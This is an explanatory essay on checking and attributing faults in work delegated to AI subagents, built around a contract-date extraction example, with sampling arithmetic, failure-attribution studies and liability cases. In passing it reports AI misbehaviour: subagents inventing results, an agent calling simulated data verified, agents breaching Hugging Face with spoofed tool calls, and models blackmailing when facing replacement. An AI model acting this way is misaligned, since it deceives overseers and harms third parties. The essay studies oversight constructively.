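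*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that there will be too much AI output for humans to oversee long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. In the contracts job, anyone in the purchasing department could check a single row, but there are too many rows for people to check them all.

### People check less when nothing looks wrong

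*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent delivered correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects, despite feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread evidence of the defect. Most wrong dates in a table are also silent defects.

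The researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another started verifying answers again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

Anthropic's data show a similar change with experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The increase may be reasonable if experienced users have learned which tasks Claude Code does well, and the product was also improving. Osmani (2026), in *Own the Outer Loop*, cites a more worrying Wharton study, in which nearly three quarters of people accepted an AI's answer when it was wrong.

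*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom reported less initial trust in AI-authored pull requests than in human-authored ones. But they reported much the same range of checks for both, and the survey didn't measure what they did in practice.

AI reviewers can also check less when they expect good work. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), they looked up 7.2 fewer figures per draft when told that the error rate was 3%, although it was 30%. This is a reason not to give the purchasing manager a table with a note that it is 98% correct, though it isn't evidence about people.

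Telling her to be careful probably won't help much either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. Her checklist could link each row to the right contract and show what the contract costs per year. The company could also add a few deliberately wrong rows, as it does when testing an AI reviewer. If she finds only three out of five, the company has reason to trust her other approvals less.

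### What a clean sample rules out

In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a random sample and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the number of defects. Suppose the purchasing manager spends ten hours comparing 60 randomly chosen rows with their contracts and finds that all 60 are correct.

To see how many errors could remain, suppose that *D* of the 1,000 rows are wrong. The chance that the first row she picks is correct is (1,000 − *D*)/1,000. If it is correct, the chance that the second is also correct is (999 − *D*)/999, and so on. Multiplying the 60 fractions gives the chance that all 60 rows are correct.

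| Wrong rows in the table | Chance that 60 random rows are all correct |
|---|---|
| 20 | 28.7% |
| 47 | 5.1% |
| 48 | 4.8% |

By the usual 95% standard, the clean sample rules out 48 or more errors, because a table with that many would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The table could still contain 47 errors, more than twice the expected 20. Dividing 3 by the number of rows inspected gives a quick approximation of the maximum error rate, which is 5% for 60 rows. This works because e⁻³ is about 0.05.

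The size of the table hardly affects this rate. If a reviewer checks 60 rows in a table of 10,000 contracts and finds no errors, the table could still contain more than 480 errors.

If the purchasing manager wants to rule out five or more errors, she needs a much larger sample. Suppose exactly five rows are wrong. A sample of *n* rows misses them only if all five are among the rows she doesn't read, and the chance of that is:

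(1,000 − *n*)/1,000 × (999 − *n*)/999 × (998 − *n*)/998 × (997 − *n*)/997 × (996 − *n*)/996

This chance is 5.04% for 449 rows and 4.99% for 450, so she has to inspect 450 rows and find no errors. That takes 75 hours, or nearly two working weeks. It would be pointless on a table with 20 errors, because the sample would contain about nine of them. The larger sample makes sense only after other checks have removed most of the errors.

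These limits assume that she recognises every wrong row she reads. If she notices only 80% of them and all 60 rows look correct, the table could still contain up to about 60 errors. Finding an error also raises the limit. If one of the 60 rows is wrong, the table could contain as many as 74 errors.

### Errors that cluster by subagent

For convenience, the purchasing manager might check three whole subagent reports of 20 rows each instead of 60 rows scattered across many reports. This takes the same time but can be much less informative, because a subagent that misunderstands its brief may get every row wrong.

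Suppose 15 of the 50 subagents counted notice in working days when she wanted calendar days. The chance that three randomly chosen reports all come from the other 35 is 35/50 × 34/49 × 33/48, or 33%. She would then read 60 correct rows and none of the 300 wrong ones. Once she knows which unit a subagent used in its first row, she learns almost nothing more about this problem from its other 19 rows.

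The table compares three ways of choosing rows by their chance of finding at least one error.

| Errors in the table | Three whole batches (60 rows) | 60 rows at random | One row from every batch (50 rows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 batches in the wrong unit | 67% | almost 100% | 100% |
| One batch entirely wrong | 6% | 71% | 100% |
| 20 errors scattered at random | 71% | 71% | 65% |

Inspecting one row per batch is the best choice here, because it always finds the clustered errors and does nearly as well on the scattered ones with ten fewer rows. It works only if the inspector knows which unit the table should use. A temporary worker who sees "30 business days" in the contract and 30 in the table may pass the row, and do the same in the other 14 batches. Whoever inspects the rows needs the brief and the purchasing manager's answer about which unit she wants.

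Checking a single row is also a weak test of a subagent that gets only some rows wrong. If five of its 20 rows are wrong, an inspector who checks one random row will find an error 25% of the time. Checking three rows per batch raises that to 60%, but the inspector must then read 150 contracts. It takes less work to check one row per batch first, then check more rows in any batch where that row is wrong.

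### Choosing the rest by risk

Checking one row from every batch takes half of the purchasing manager's two days. She can spend the other half on contracts where an error is more likely or would do more harm. GitLab, which sells software development tools, similarly advises customers to match the depth of review to the risk of a change, so that a change to access permissions gets more scrutiny than one to documentation. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani writes that how much review a change needs depends almost entirely on its "blast radius", the damage it could do.

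The cost of an undetected error is the easiest factor to use. Suppose the 50 largest contracts cost $100,000 a year each and the other 950 cost $2,000 each. If 2% of rows were wrong and each wrong row led to a missed deadline and an extra year's payments, the expected loss would be $100,000 on the large contracts and $38,000 on the rest. Reading the 50 largest contracts would therefore address 72% of the expected loss, compared with 5% for 50 contracts chosen at random.

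Actions that nobody can undo also need a check beforehand. Reading a contract before sending its cancellation letter wouldn't catch subagent 12's mistake, though. The company has to cancel the contract in question by 3 October 2026, but the table puts the deadline at 12 December, so nobody would be preparing a letter in time to notice the error.

The purchasing manager could instead read each contract six months before the deadline in the table. She would open this one in June, with time to spare. If the deadlines are spread evenly over three years, she would read about 28 contracts a month, which would take less than five hours. The rule fails if the table is wrong by more than six months or lists a contract as non-renewing when it does renew.

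Disagreements between separate readings point directly to errors. If two subagents' errors are independent, the roughly 39 contracts on which they disagree include nearly all of the 20 that the first subagent got wrong, so reading those is a far better use of time than reading 39 at random. Mistakes that both subagents share never show up as disagreements, and an AI reviewer may miss them too.

Unfamiliar work is worth inspecting even when nothing seems wrong. The company may know how often its subagents misread its standard template, but that rate doesn't apply to contracts in another language or contracts that a supplier drafted. A person can read a few contracts of each unfamiliar type to find out whether the rest need attention.

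Random sampling is still useful because these rules find only the kinds of error that someone anticipated. Suppose a small supplier uses an unusual template that every subagent misreads in the same way. None of its contracts would be selected for inspection, because they are low-value and the readings agree. Inspecting the riskiest rows also can't show how accurate the whole table is. If ten of the 100 riskiest rows are wrong, the error rate among the other 900 could be much lower, or about the same if the rules are poor at identifying risk. If a random sample of 60 from those 900 contained no errors, it would rule out 43 or more errors among the 900 with 95% confidence.

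He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and tracking which code people no longer look at. In the contracts job, the orchestrator could mark each row with how it was checked, so that the purchasing manager knows which dates were checked only by AI.

The number of cases sent to a person also needs a limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", where agents produce work faster than people can oversee it and repeated requests for approval make people review by reflex. If the rules select 400 contracts and the purchasing manager has time for 100, she should rank them and check only the top 100, because hurrying through all 400 would make each check less reliable.

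### Checking the first batches before the rest start

If the brief is wrong, an inspection after the job finds the mistake only after all 50 subagents have followed it. The orchestrator can instead run the six trial batches first and hold the other 44 until someone has read one row from each of the six, which takes an hour. If each subagent has a 30% chance of counting working days, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the six will.

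This early check is most valuable when the work is hard to repeat or takes effect immediately. If the subagents were sending cancellation letters, letters based on a wrong convention could reach hundreds of suppliers before anyone noticed. In the contracts job, the orchestrator can rerun the other 44 batches for about 2.6 million tokens, so waiting saves some money and a second round of inspection. The purchasing manager could skip the wait if the same brief and model worked well last spring, but a tidy first few rows would not be a good enough reason.

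Six good batches don't replace the inspection at the end, because the trial would probably miss a single subagent that misread its brief.

### Work that only an expert can judge

Anyone with the contract can check a renewal date, but some work has no source to check it against. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and the computing power it needed for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

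The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, handled all the engineering. They wrote code to reproduce every result, and the researchers found no significant attempt to fake success. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the orchestrators, which had instructions to double-check them, caught all five. The work would pass most of the checks described so far.

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected mainly to the agents' judgment. The agents drew conclusions that went far beyond their experiments, which used small, hand-picked or synthetic data. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in data, found that they failed, and concluded that no method of that kind could work. A reader who checked each experiment separately could have found every number correct and still missed that the conclusions were unsupported.

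AI reviewers found many of the same flaws, and the agents' own review process never accepted a draft. But the reviews listed the most serious problems alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Since both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A second attempt at one of the questions using GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same failings, so the results probably don't depend on one model or its software. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

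This kind of inspection is expensive because it takes days from someone who already knows the question well. Less specialised reviewers would be cheaper but might miss a lot. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had inserted into a manuscript, and training the reviewers helped little.

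An expert's time may therefore be more useful at the start of a job than at the end. One of the two agents planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five, and both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. An expert who saw the choice of data at that point could have objected before the agent worked with it for several more days. Kirgis and colleagues did not test early expert review, so its benefit is unknown.

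In the contracts job, the lawyer could similarly rule on types of clause before the subagents interpret them. If 60 contracts say they renew "unless the parties agree otherwise" and it isn't clear what counts as an agreement, one ruling covers all 60. The lawyer should also see a few of the contracts in full, because the orchestrator may have grouped clauses that differ in a legally important way.

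### Looking at results or reading the work

Some software developers argue that people should stop reading AI-written code and judge it by what it does. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the dispute and quotes a rule that the company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others want people to stay involved and accountable at every step.

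In *Software 2.0*, Stannard gives a practical argument for judging results. He maintains a security-critical tool without reading its AI-written code, and says the project would not exist if he had to read the code. When the tool fails in use, he can usually analyse the failures in a day or two and improve the next version. This approach suits work whose failures appear quickly and do little harm before someone fixes them.

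A developer's account on Tech Trenches shows that each method can catch faults the other misses. Over 17 pull requests, he recorded 32 corrections after the agent had written the code, and he says none of the faults reached users. His agent also runs the finished application in a browser, takes screenshots and checks that the database has saved the messages.

In one case, the application hid the "copy" button from people who weren't logged in. Two AI reviewers read the code and defended hiding the button, because visitors weren't supposed to change anything. The developer pointed out that copying text changes nothing on the server. Anyone using the application could have noticed the missing button, but only someone who knew what visitors needed would have recognised it as a fault.

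Another fault let any user write in someone else's chat by changing an ID in the request. Ordinary use would not have revealed it, and an AI reviewer found it by reading the code. One person's record of his own project, without a comparison, can't show which method finds more faults.

In the contracts job, the purchasing manager should compare a row with its contract and open the subagent's transcript only if they differ. A transcript contains 20 contracts and takes hours to read, and reading it first would show her the subagent's interpretation before she had formed her own. Waiting for the final outcome would be too late, because she would learn about a wrong date only when a supplier refused her cancellation.

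It is better for her to read 100 contracts in full than to check each row against only the subagent's quotation. At two minutes a row, she could check 450 rows against their quotations in 15 hours, which fits into her two days. But software has already made that comparison, and an error it missed is likely to depend on something the subagent didn't quote, such as the date on the cover page.

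## Tracing a fault and settling who answers for it

Suppose a wrong notice period gets past every check. One of the contracts renews on 1 January 2027, and the table gives its notice period as 30 days. The company sends its cancellation letter on 27 November 2026, five days before the deadline it calculated. But the contract requires 30 business days, or six weeks, so the letter was due by 20 November. The supplier rejects the cancellation, and the company has to pay for another year.

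The purchasing manager wants to know which step caused the fault, so that she can prevent the next one. Her employer wants to know who could have prevented this one. Someone also has to bear the loss. Finding the agent that made the mistake doesn't settle all three matters, because that agent may have lacked the information to avoid it, and it can't pay.

### Following the error back

The row is number 731, from batch 37. Suppose the brief asked for a quotation with each answer but said only that the notice period should be "in days". An investigator can work backwards from the table.

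| Record | What it contains for row 731 | What the investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Combined table | 30 days | The error reached the purchasing manager |
| Subagent 37's report | 30, with the quotation "thirty (30) business days" | The orchestrator copied the figure correctly |
| Subagent 37's transcript | The contract's full notice clause | The subagent opened the file and found the right clause |
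| Brief | "Give the notice period in days" | The instructions allowed either unit |

The subagent read the right clause and gave an answer that its instructions allowed. If the report had contained 42 and the table 30, the fault would have been in the merging, and rereading the contract would not have explained it. If the transcript had contained no text from the contract, the subagent would have claimed work it had not done.

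In the other batches, 14 more subagents also counted working days, which supports the same conclusion. Anyone who looked only at row 731 might blame subagent 37 for a careless conversion.

If the purchasing manager asked for calendar days and the orchestrator left that out of the brief, the fault began with the orchestrator. If neither of them raised the matter, her request was incomplete and the orchestrator failed to ask. The investigator needs the record of their conversation to tell these cases apart.

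Standing instructions can also contain the fault. In one test in *TRACE (2026)*, an instruction file sets the limit for ordinary invoice payments at $50,000, although company policy sets it at $25,000. An agent with a $45,000 invoice follows the file and skips the procurement department. It also ignores a field in the data that requires a procurement review, and correcting the file would not fix this second weakness.

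Faults in the task description are a substantial minority of known failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 13 of them, the fault entered during task setup. Ten of the 13 were handover faults, in which a lead agent typically gave its team a garbled or different task. The share may differ elsewhere because all ten came from one type of system, and because an AI model, Claude, classified the runs and no human checked its consistency.

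Sometimes no agent is at fault. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 runs of another system and found 25 in which a content filter had stopped the orchestrator and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who had earlier labelled these runs blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success (2026)* excluded 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

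### Naming the agent and the step automatically

Tracing a fault by hand is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their first judgments and settled those by discussion.

The experts looked for the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it, and continuing properly from there, would turn the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. In row 731, correcting either the brief or subagent 37's choice of unit would have produced the right answer. The brief came first, so the decisive error is the orchestrator's. This rule is a convention for choosing between two real causes, and it covers only agents, so it can't be used to assign the fault to the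 purchasing manager.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same errors. It was best at naming the agent when shown the whole log at once, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. It was best at naming the step when shown the log one step at a time, but its average accuracy was only 14.2%. On the longest logs (93 to 130 steps), every method's accuracy at naming the step fell to almost zero.

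Newer methods give the model more help in connecting the steps. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the model map which steps used the results of earlier ones, mark suspicious steps, and trace where each error came from and what it affected. In one example, an agent retrieves a correct table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16 another agent leaves out a film while comparing two lists, and at step 19 the system reports a total that is one too low. The map connects the three steps, and the method correctly identifies step 16 as the source of the error.

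*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and follows the handovers back. It gives the model the connected steps in detail and an outline of the rest. On 1,140 long runs, this took about 22,000 tokens per run, compared with 52,000 for reading the whole log.

| Study and model | Failed runs | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o | The original 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
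| Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The original 184 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, GLM-5.2 | The original 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash | 1,140 runs, averaging 156 steps | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Zhang and colleagues gave equal weight to a group of short runs and a smaller group of long ones, while the 2026 studies weighted every run equally. Weighting every run equally would raise the 14.2% to about 16%, so most of the improvement is real. Better models account for part of it. With GLM-5.2, the best of the three 2025 methods found 31.5% of the steps, and Deng and colleagues' method found 52.7%. These are the researchers' own measurements of their methods.

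Deng and colleagues also report 80.3% accuracy on 300 runs from a newer collection, Who&When Pro. *ReCast (2026)* explains that the collection's makers planted one error in each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, so they knew the cause. But planting an error can leave marks that make it easier to detect. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step separately. In two of the collection's systems, it found the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a tool can trace natural ones. This concern is greatest for tools trained on the collection's answers, whereas Deng and colleagues used general models.

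A tool's score is only as reliable as the labels it is measured against, and people also find long runs harder to label. In *TRAJDEBUG (2026)*, three annotators labeled each failed run. Their agreement on the decisive step had a kappa of 0.91 for customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, but 0.67 for programming runs, which averaged 120.

At these accuracies, an investigator can use an automatic verdict to decide where to look first, but it's too weak to support a refund claim. Verdicts are more useful in bulk. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods identified which agent in one system failed most often, despite getting many individual cases wrong.

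The contracts job avoids much of this difficulty because its subagents work separately. The row number identifies the batch and the subagent without a model's opinion. The investigator then only has to find out whether the fault lies in the brief, the reading, the merging or the software.

### Testing a suspected cause

A log can make an explanation plausible without showing it is right. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual (2026)* argues that anyone who blames something in an agent's history for a failure should restart the same agent from the same saved point, with only that thing changed.

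For row 731, the orchestrator can give the contract to new subagents, some with the original brief and some with a version that adds "in calendar days". One run of each would prove little. If a subagent with the original brief has a 70% chance of choosing calendar days, that run will usually produce the right answer too. Ten runs of the original brief would all choose calendar days only 2.8% of the time (0.7^10). If several of them return 30 and all ten runs with the new brief return 42, the original brief is a cause. The 20 runs take about 60,000 tokens.

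Rerunning a job can test a cause, but it often doesn't fix anything. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have fixed 35 of the 95 failures. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or a rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. If a company responds to the error in row 731 by giving batch 37 to a new subagent with the old brief, it has a 30% chance of getting the same error again.

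### Records to keep

None of this is possible unless the software saves the right records while the job is running.

| Record | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Identifiers for the job, batch, subagent and row | Which run produced the value |
| The exact brief and the version of any shared rulings | What the subagent had to go on |
| Versions of the model, software and instruction files | Whether anyone can repeat the run |
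| Tool calls and their results | What the subagent opened and received |
| The original report and every later change to the row | Where the value changed, and who or what changed it |
| Results of checks, and approvals with a name, a time and what the approver saw | Who accepted the row, and on what evidence |

A full transcript may not show what text was available to the model at a particular step, because the software may have shortened the earlier text by then. The research collection TraceElephant therefore also stores the agent's context at every step, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong? (2026)*. Someone investigating why a subagent failed to account for the first contract in its batch would need this record.

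The company also has to keep the records for longer than Claude Code's default of 30 days, since a wrong renewal date may do no harm for three years. At about four characters per token, the text of all 1,000 contracts comes to roughly 12 megabytes, so even several copies are cheap to store. Confidentiality is a more serious concern. The transcripts contain the contracts, so they need the same access restrictions.

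Even a complete set of transcripts may be unreliable. In August 2026, METR reported on its investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation the month before. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. One agent's transcript would not have shown the scale of this, so reconstructing what happened meant combining the records of many agents. Some transcripts also contained spoofed tool calls, which are fake entries made to look genuine.

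Spoofing weakens the case for trusting tool records over an agent's own account, because that case depends on the software writing the records where the agent can't alter or imitate them. In the contracts job, the file server can keep its own log of which files each subagent opened, and an investigator can compare that log with the transcripts. Records are also better evidence of what agents did than of why they did it. METR wrote only that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation was scored.

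### Who could have prevented it

Several agents and people could have stopped the error in row 731. The orchestrator could have asked which unit to use. Subagent 37 could have written "30 business days" instead of 30. The orchestrator then received the number next to a quotation containing the word "business" and could have noticed the difference. Whoever wrote the software rule that passed the row could have made it compare units as well as the two numbers.

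Logs often contain warnings that nobody uses. Wang and colleagues found that in 68 of their 95 failed runs, evidence that contradicted the error appeared before the run ended. Agents acted on it in seven of those runs, and in 19 an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One agent asked to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

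Wang and colleagues also considered which safeguards could have stopped each failure. An independent reviewer that read the unused evidence could have stopped 74% of them, and a precise task agreement at the start could have stopped 67%. These figures are judgments based on the logs, since nobody reran the jobs with the safeguards in place. They add up to more than 100% because more than one safeguard could have stopped some of the failures.

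This is a problem for any scheme that divides responsibility into shares. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) proposes one based on how much authority each party hands over, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent's share is the product of all the handovers down to it, multiplied by the fraction of authority it keeps. The last agent in the chain keeps everything it receives. Suppose the purchasing manager hands 0.8 of her authority to the orchestrator, which hands half of that to a subagent. The orchestrator and the subagent each have a share of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

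Sun states that the shares always add up to one, but here they add up to 0.8. The sum always equals the fraction of authority passed on in the first handover, so it is one only if the principal hands over everything. The missing 0.2 is the authority that the purchasing manager kept, and assigning her that share would bring the sum to one.

Even with a correct sum, the formula would have a worse problem, because it assigns all responsibility to the last agent if every handover is complete. Subagent 37 would bear 100% and the orchestrator nothing, although the orchestrator wrote the ambiguous brief. The formula measures who had the authority to decide, not who could have prevented the fault. Sun has not yet reported any experiments with it.

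### Where the chain of responsibility ends

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) offers a better starting point. Suppose A delegates a job to B, and B delegates part of it to C. B has to check C's work and answer to A for all of it. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims from B under their agreement, and B then claims from C.

B also gives A a signed statement for each piece of work it has checked. A examines B's own work and confirms that B checked C's properly, without inspecting C directly. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority.

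The rule that B answers for C works well in the contracts job. The orchestrator wrote the brief, chose how to split the work and accepted the report, so "subagent 37 made the mistake" is no defence. The rule also gives whoever runs the orchestrator a reason to pay for checks.

The next step, in which B claims from C, doesn't work because subagent 37 has no money and ended when it reported. The framework would have agents put down a deposit that they lose if their work is bad, and build a record that affects whether they get more work. A temporary subagent has nothing to deposit and no reputation of its own that outlasts the job. The orchestrator has no assets either, so its promise to accept full liability at a firebreak is worthless unless a person or firm guarantees it.

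The chain therefore has to run between people and firms, with each agent counted as part of whoever operates it. If the company runs the orchestrator and all 50 subagents itself, it has nobody further down the chain to claim from. If it pays another firm to run a specialised contract-reading agent, both parties have assets and there is an agreement between them, so the rule works as its designers intended.

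A signed statement would prove that the orchestrator accepted the report on row 731, but the notice period would still be wrong. *Trust, Accountability and AI Coding Swarms*, a practitioner's post on jedi.be that grew out of a conversation with Claude, draws on Mark Burgess's promise theory, in which no agent can make a promise on behalf of another. The post also raises the question of whose name goes on 44,000 lines of code that no human has looked at. If the firm behind the agents has to answer for the work, it should settle that before the work starts.

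### User, deployer or developer

Three parties could bear the duty. The user, here the purchasing manager, gives the system its job. The deployer, here her company, is the organisation that uses the system in its business. The developer makes the model or the product around it.

Only the purchasing manager could have settled which unit she needed, because she knows what the table is for. She can reasonably answer for that decision if someone asked her to make it, and for the rows she inspected. But she can't read all 1,000 contracts, and if the company gives her an afternoon to approve the whole table, she will be signing for rows she hasn't checked. Tomašev and colleagues warn against making someone a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for a person who is there to take the blame for an outcome they have no real control over.

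The developer controls things that neither the purchasing manager nor her company can inspect or repair. If row 731 had been wrong because of a software fault, such as the one that made Claude Code return error messages as findings, the developer would have been best placed to prevent it. But the developer can't know which unit a particular customer wants. Software suppliers also commonly limit their liability in their terms, so the company may recover little even when the product is at fault.

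The company is therefore the most sensible party to hold responsible by default. It chose the system, decided how much checking to pay for and keeps the savings. It also signed the supplier's contract, so it owes the supplier another year's payments whichever agent got the notice period wrong, and it can only try to recover the money from someone else afterwards.

A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's website chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket after his grandmother's death and apply for the bereavement discount later. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It argued, among other things, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

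British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument. It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The correct policy was on another page of the same site, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. This small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is relevant to delegated work because the tribunal could decide who owed the money without finding out which part of the chatbot had failed.

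In the second case, reported by the Associated Press in October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund the final instalment of the A$440,000 that the Australian government had paid for a report. The report cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. Deloitte agreed to the refund without publicly confirming that the model had caused the errors. The government had a contract with Deloitte, so it did not need to trace the fault through Deloitte's tools.

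Both organisations were deployers that had given faulty information to someone outside. Neither case settles what a deployer can recover from a developer, or how a company should treat the employee who used the system. The remedies also differed in size, as Moffatt received roughly what the wrong answer had cost him, while the Australian government got back part of a fee. In the contracts job, a refund of the processing fee would do little to help a company that owes a supplier $100,000 for another year. A company that hires an outside firm to produce the table should agree beforehand whether the firm must correct the rows, return its fee or cover any resulting losses.

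Money for row 731 is only part of the remedy, because the same brief put another 299 rows in the wrong unit and most of their deadlines may still be ahead. With the brief's version number and the quotations on file, software can list every row that a subagent counted in working days and recalculate the notice periods before the next letter is due.

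## What carries over from outsourced human work

The company could have given its 1,000 contracts to people instead, by posting each one as a small task on a crowd-work website, hiring temporary staff for a month, or paying a contracting firm for a finished table. Businesses have long bought work from people they hardly know. Some of their methods for getting good work also suit subagents, but others work only on someone who wants money or another job.

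| | Crowd workers | Temporary staff | Contracting firm | Subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Some return for later tasks | Learn during their stay | Keeps staff and files between jobs | Ends with the job unless someone saves it |
| Incentives | Payment for each accepted task | Wage and hope of more work | Fee and hope of renewal | No pay, only habits from training |
| Reputation | Rating on the website | References | Name and past clients | Belongs to the model or product |
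| Variety among workers | High | Moderate | Moderate, with shared methods | Low if all are copies of one model |
| Visibility of the work | Usually just the answer | A supervisor can watch and ask | What the agreement allows | Tool calls, results and written text |
| Cost of repetition | Another payment | Another day's wages | A new fee or a dispute | More tokens |
| Liability | Little beyond withheld payment | Mostly the employer's | The firm's, up to an agreed limit | The operator's |

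### Hidden effort, hidden ability and gaps in the contract

Economists study delegation as the principal-agent problem, in which the agent who does the work has different interests from the principal who assigns it, and knows things the principal doesn't. Hidden effort, or moral hazard, occurs when a temporary worker skims the contracts but claims to have read them. Hidden ability, a form of adverse selection, occurs when a crowd worker falsely claims to understand legal English. If buyers can't recognise good workers, they pay everyone the same, and the good ones may leave for better-paid work.

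*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates hidden effort with a goldmine. A find is worth $2,000 or $500 to the owner, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. The owner can't see how hard the miner works. On a fixed wage, the miner gains nothing from extra effort, so he makes little, and the owner expects $1,000 before wages. With a $100 bonus for a large find, hard work earns the miner about $33 more on average. If that is enough to make up for the extra effort, he works hard, and the owner expects about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

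A bonus can also make the work worse. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs in which the employer can measure only some of what matters. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they have a reason to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

In their example, a homeowner can measure whether her builder finishes on time but not his attention to detail. For a fixed wage, he is willing to work a certain number of hours and divides them as she wishes, because he has no preference of his own. If she offers a bonus for finishing on time, he earns more for an hour spent on speed than for one spent on detail, so he spends all his hours on speed. If a job done with no attention to detail is worthless to her, she does best to pay a fixed wage, no matter how accurately she can measure timeliness.

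The same reasoning helps explain why firms pay contractors and employees differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus for sales or profit. A large sales bonus would give a manager a reason to neglect the company's restaurant, whereas a franchisee who neglects the restaurant damages their own property.

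Outsourcing agreements have gaps because nobody can foresee every case. A firm that has promised "a renewal date and notice period for each contract" may find a letter that cancels one of the contracts. The agreement doesn't require the firm to mention the letter, though a sensible firm would. Economists call such agreements incomplete contracts, and a common remedy is to agree in advance on who decides when something unexpected comes up. A subagent's brief has the same kind of gap, so the subagent needs permission to stop and report.

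### Whether subagents have interests of their own

Rauba and colleagues argue that these ideas apply directly to an orchestrator and its subagents. Each subagent receives material that the orchestrator doesn't see. To see all of it, the orchestrator would have to take in every file, tool result and line of reasoning, which would defeat the purpose of delegating. Even then, it couldn't read the model's internal calculations. If a subagent's goals also differ from the principal's, it may benefit from hiding or distorting what it knows. The result is agency loss, the gap between what the principal wanted and what the system did.

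Rauba and colleagues' evidence that a model's goals can differ from its user's comes mostly from experiments on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues an aim its user doesn't share. In some simulated offices, models that faced replacement used blackmail or leaked secrets. The researchers classify it as moral hazard when a model secretly acts against its user, and as adverse selection when a model behaves well until it has gained trust. They suggest borrowing remedies from economics, such as reputation systems, screening, audits and tournaments, but have not tested them on agents.

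The argument about information is sound, but it overstates the difficulty for simple jobs, because software can search 50 transcripts without the orchestrator reading them. The argument about goals is weaker. A reward only works if the agent values it, and subagent 12 earns no wage, has no career and ends when it reports, however good its table is. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that incentive design, monitoring and enforcement "do not have simple analogs for AI agents". Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they note that models have deceived evaluators in controlled tests.

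Rauba and colleagues reply that the economist's assumption of self-interest may fit models better than it fits people, because developers train models to maximise an objective. But a model trained to score well doesn't necessarily try to score well on a later job that nobody scores.

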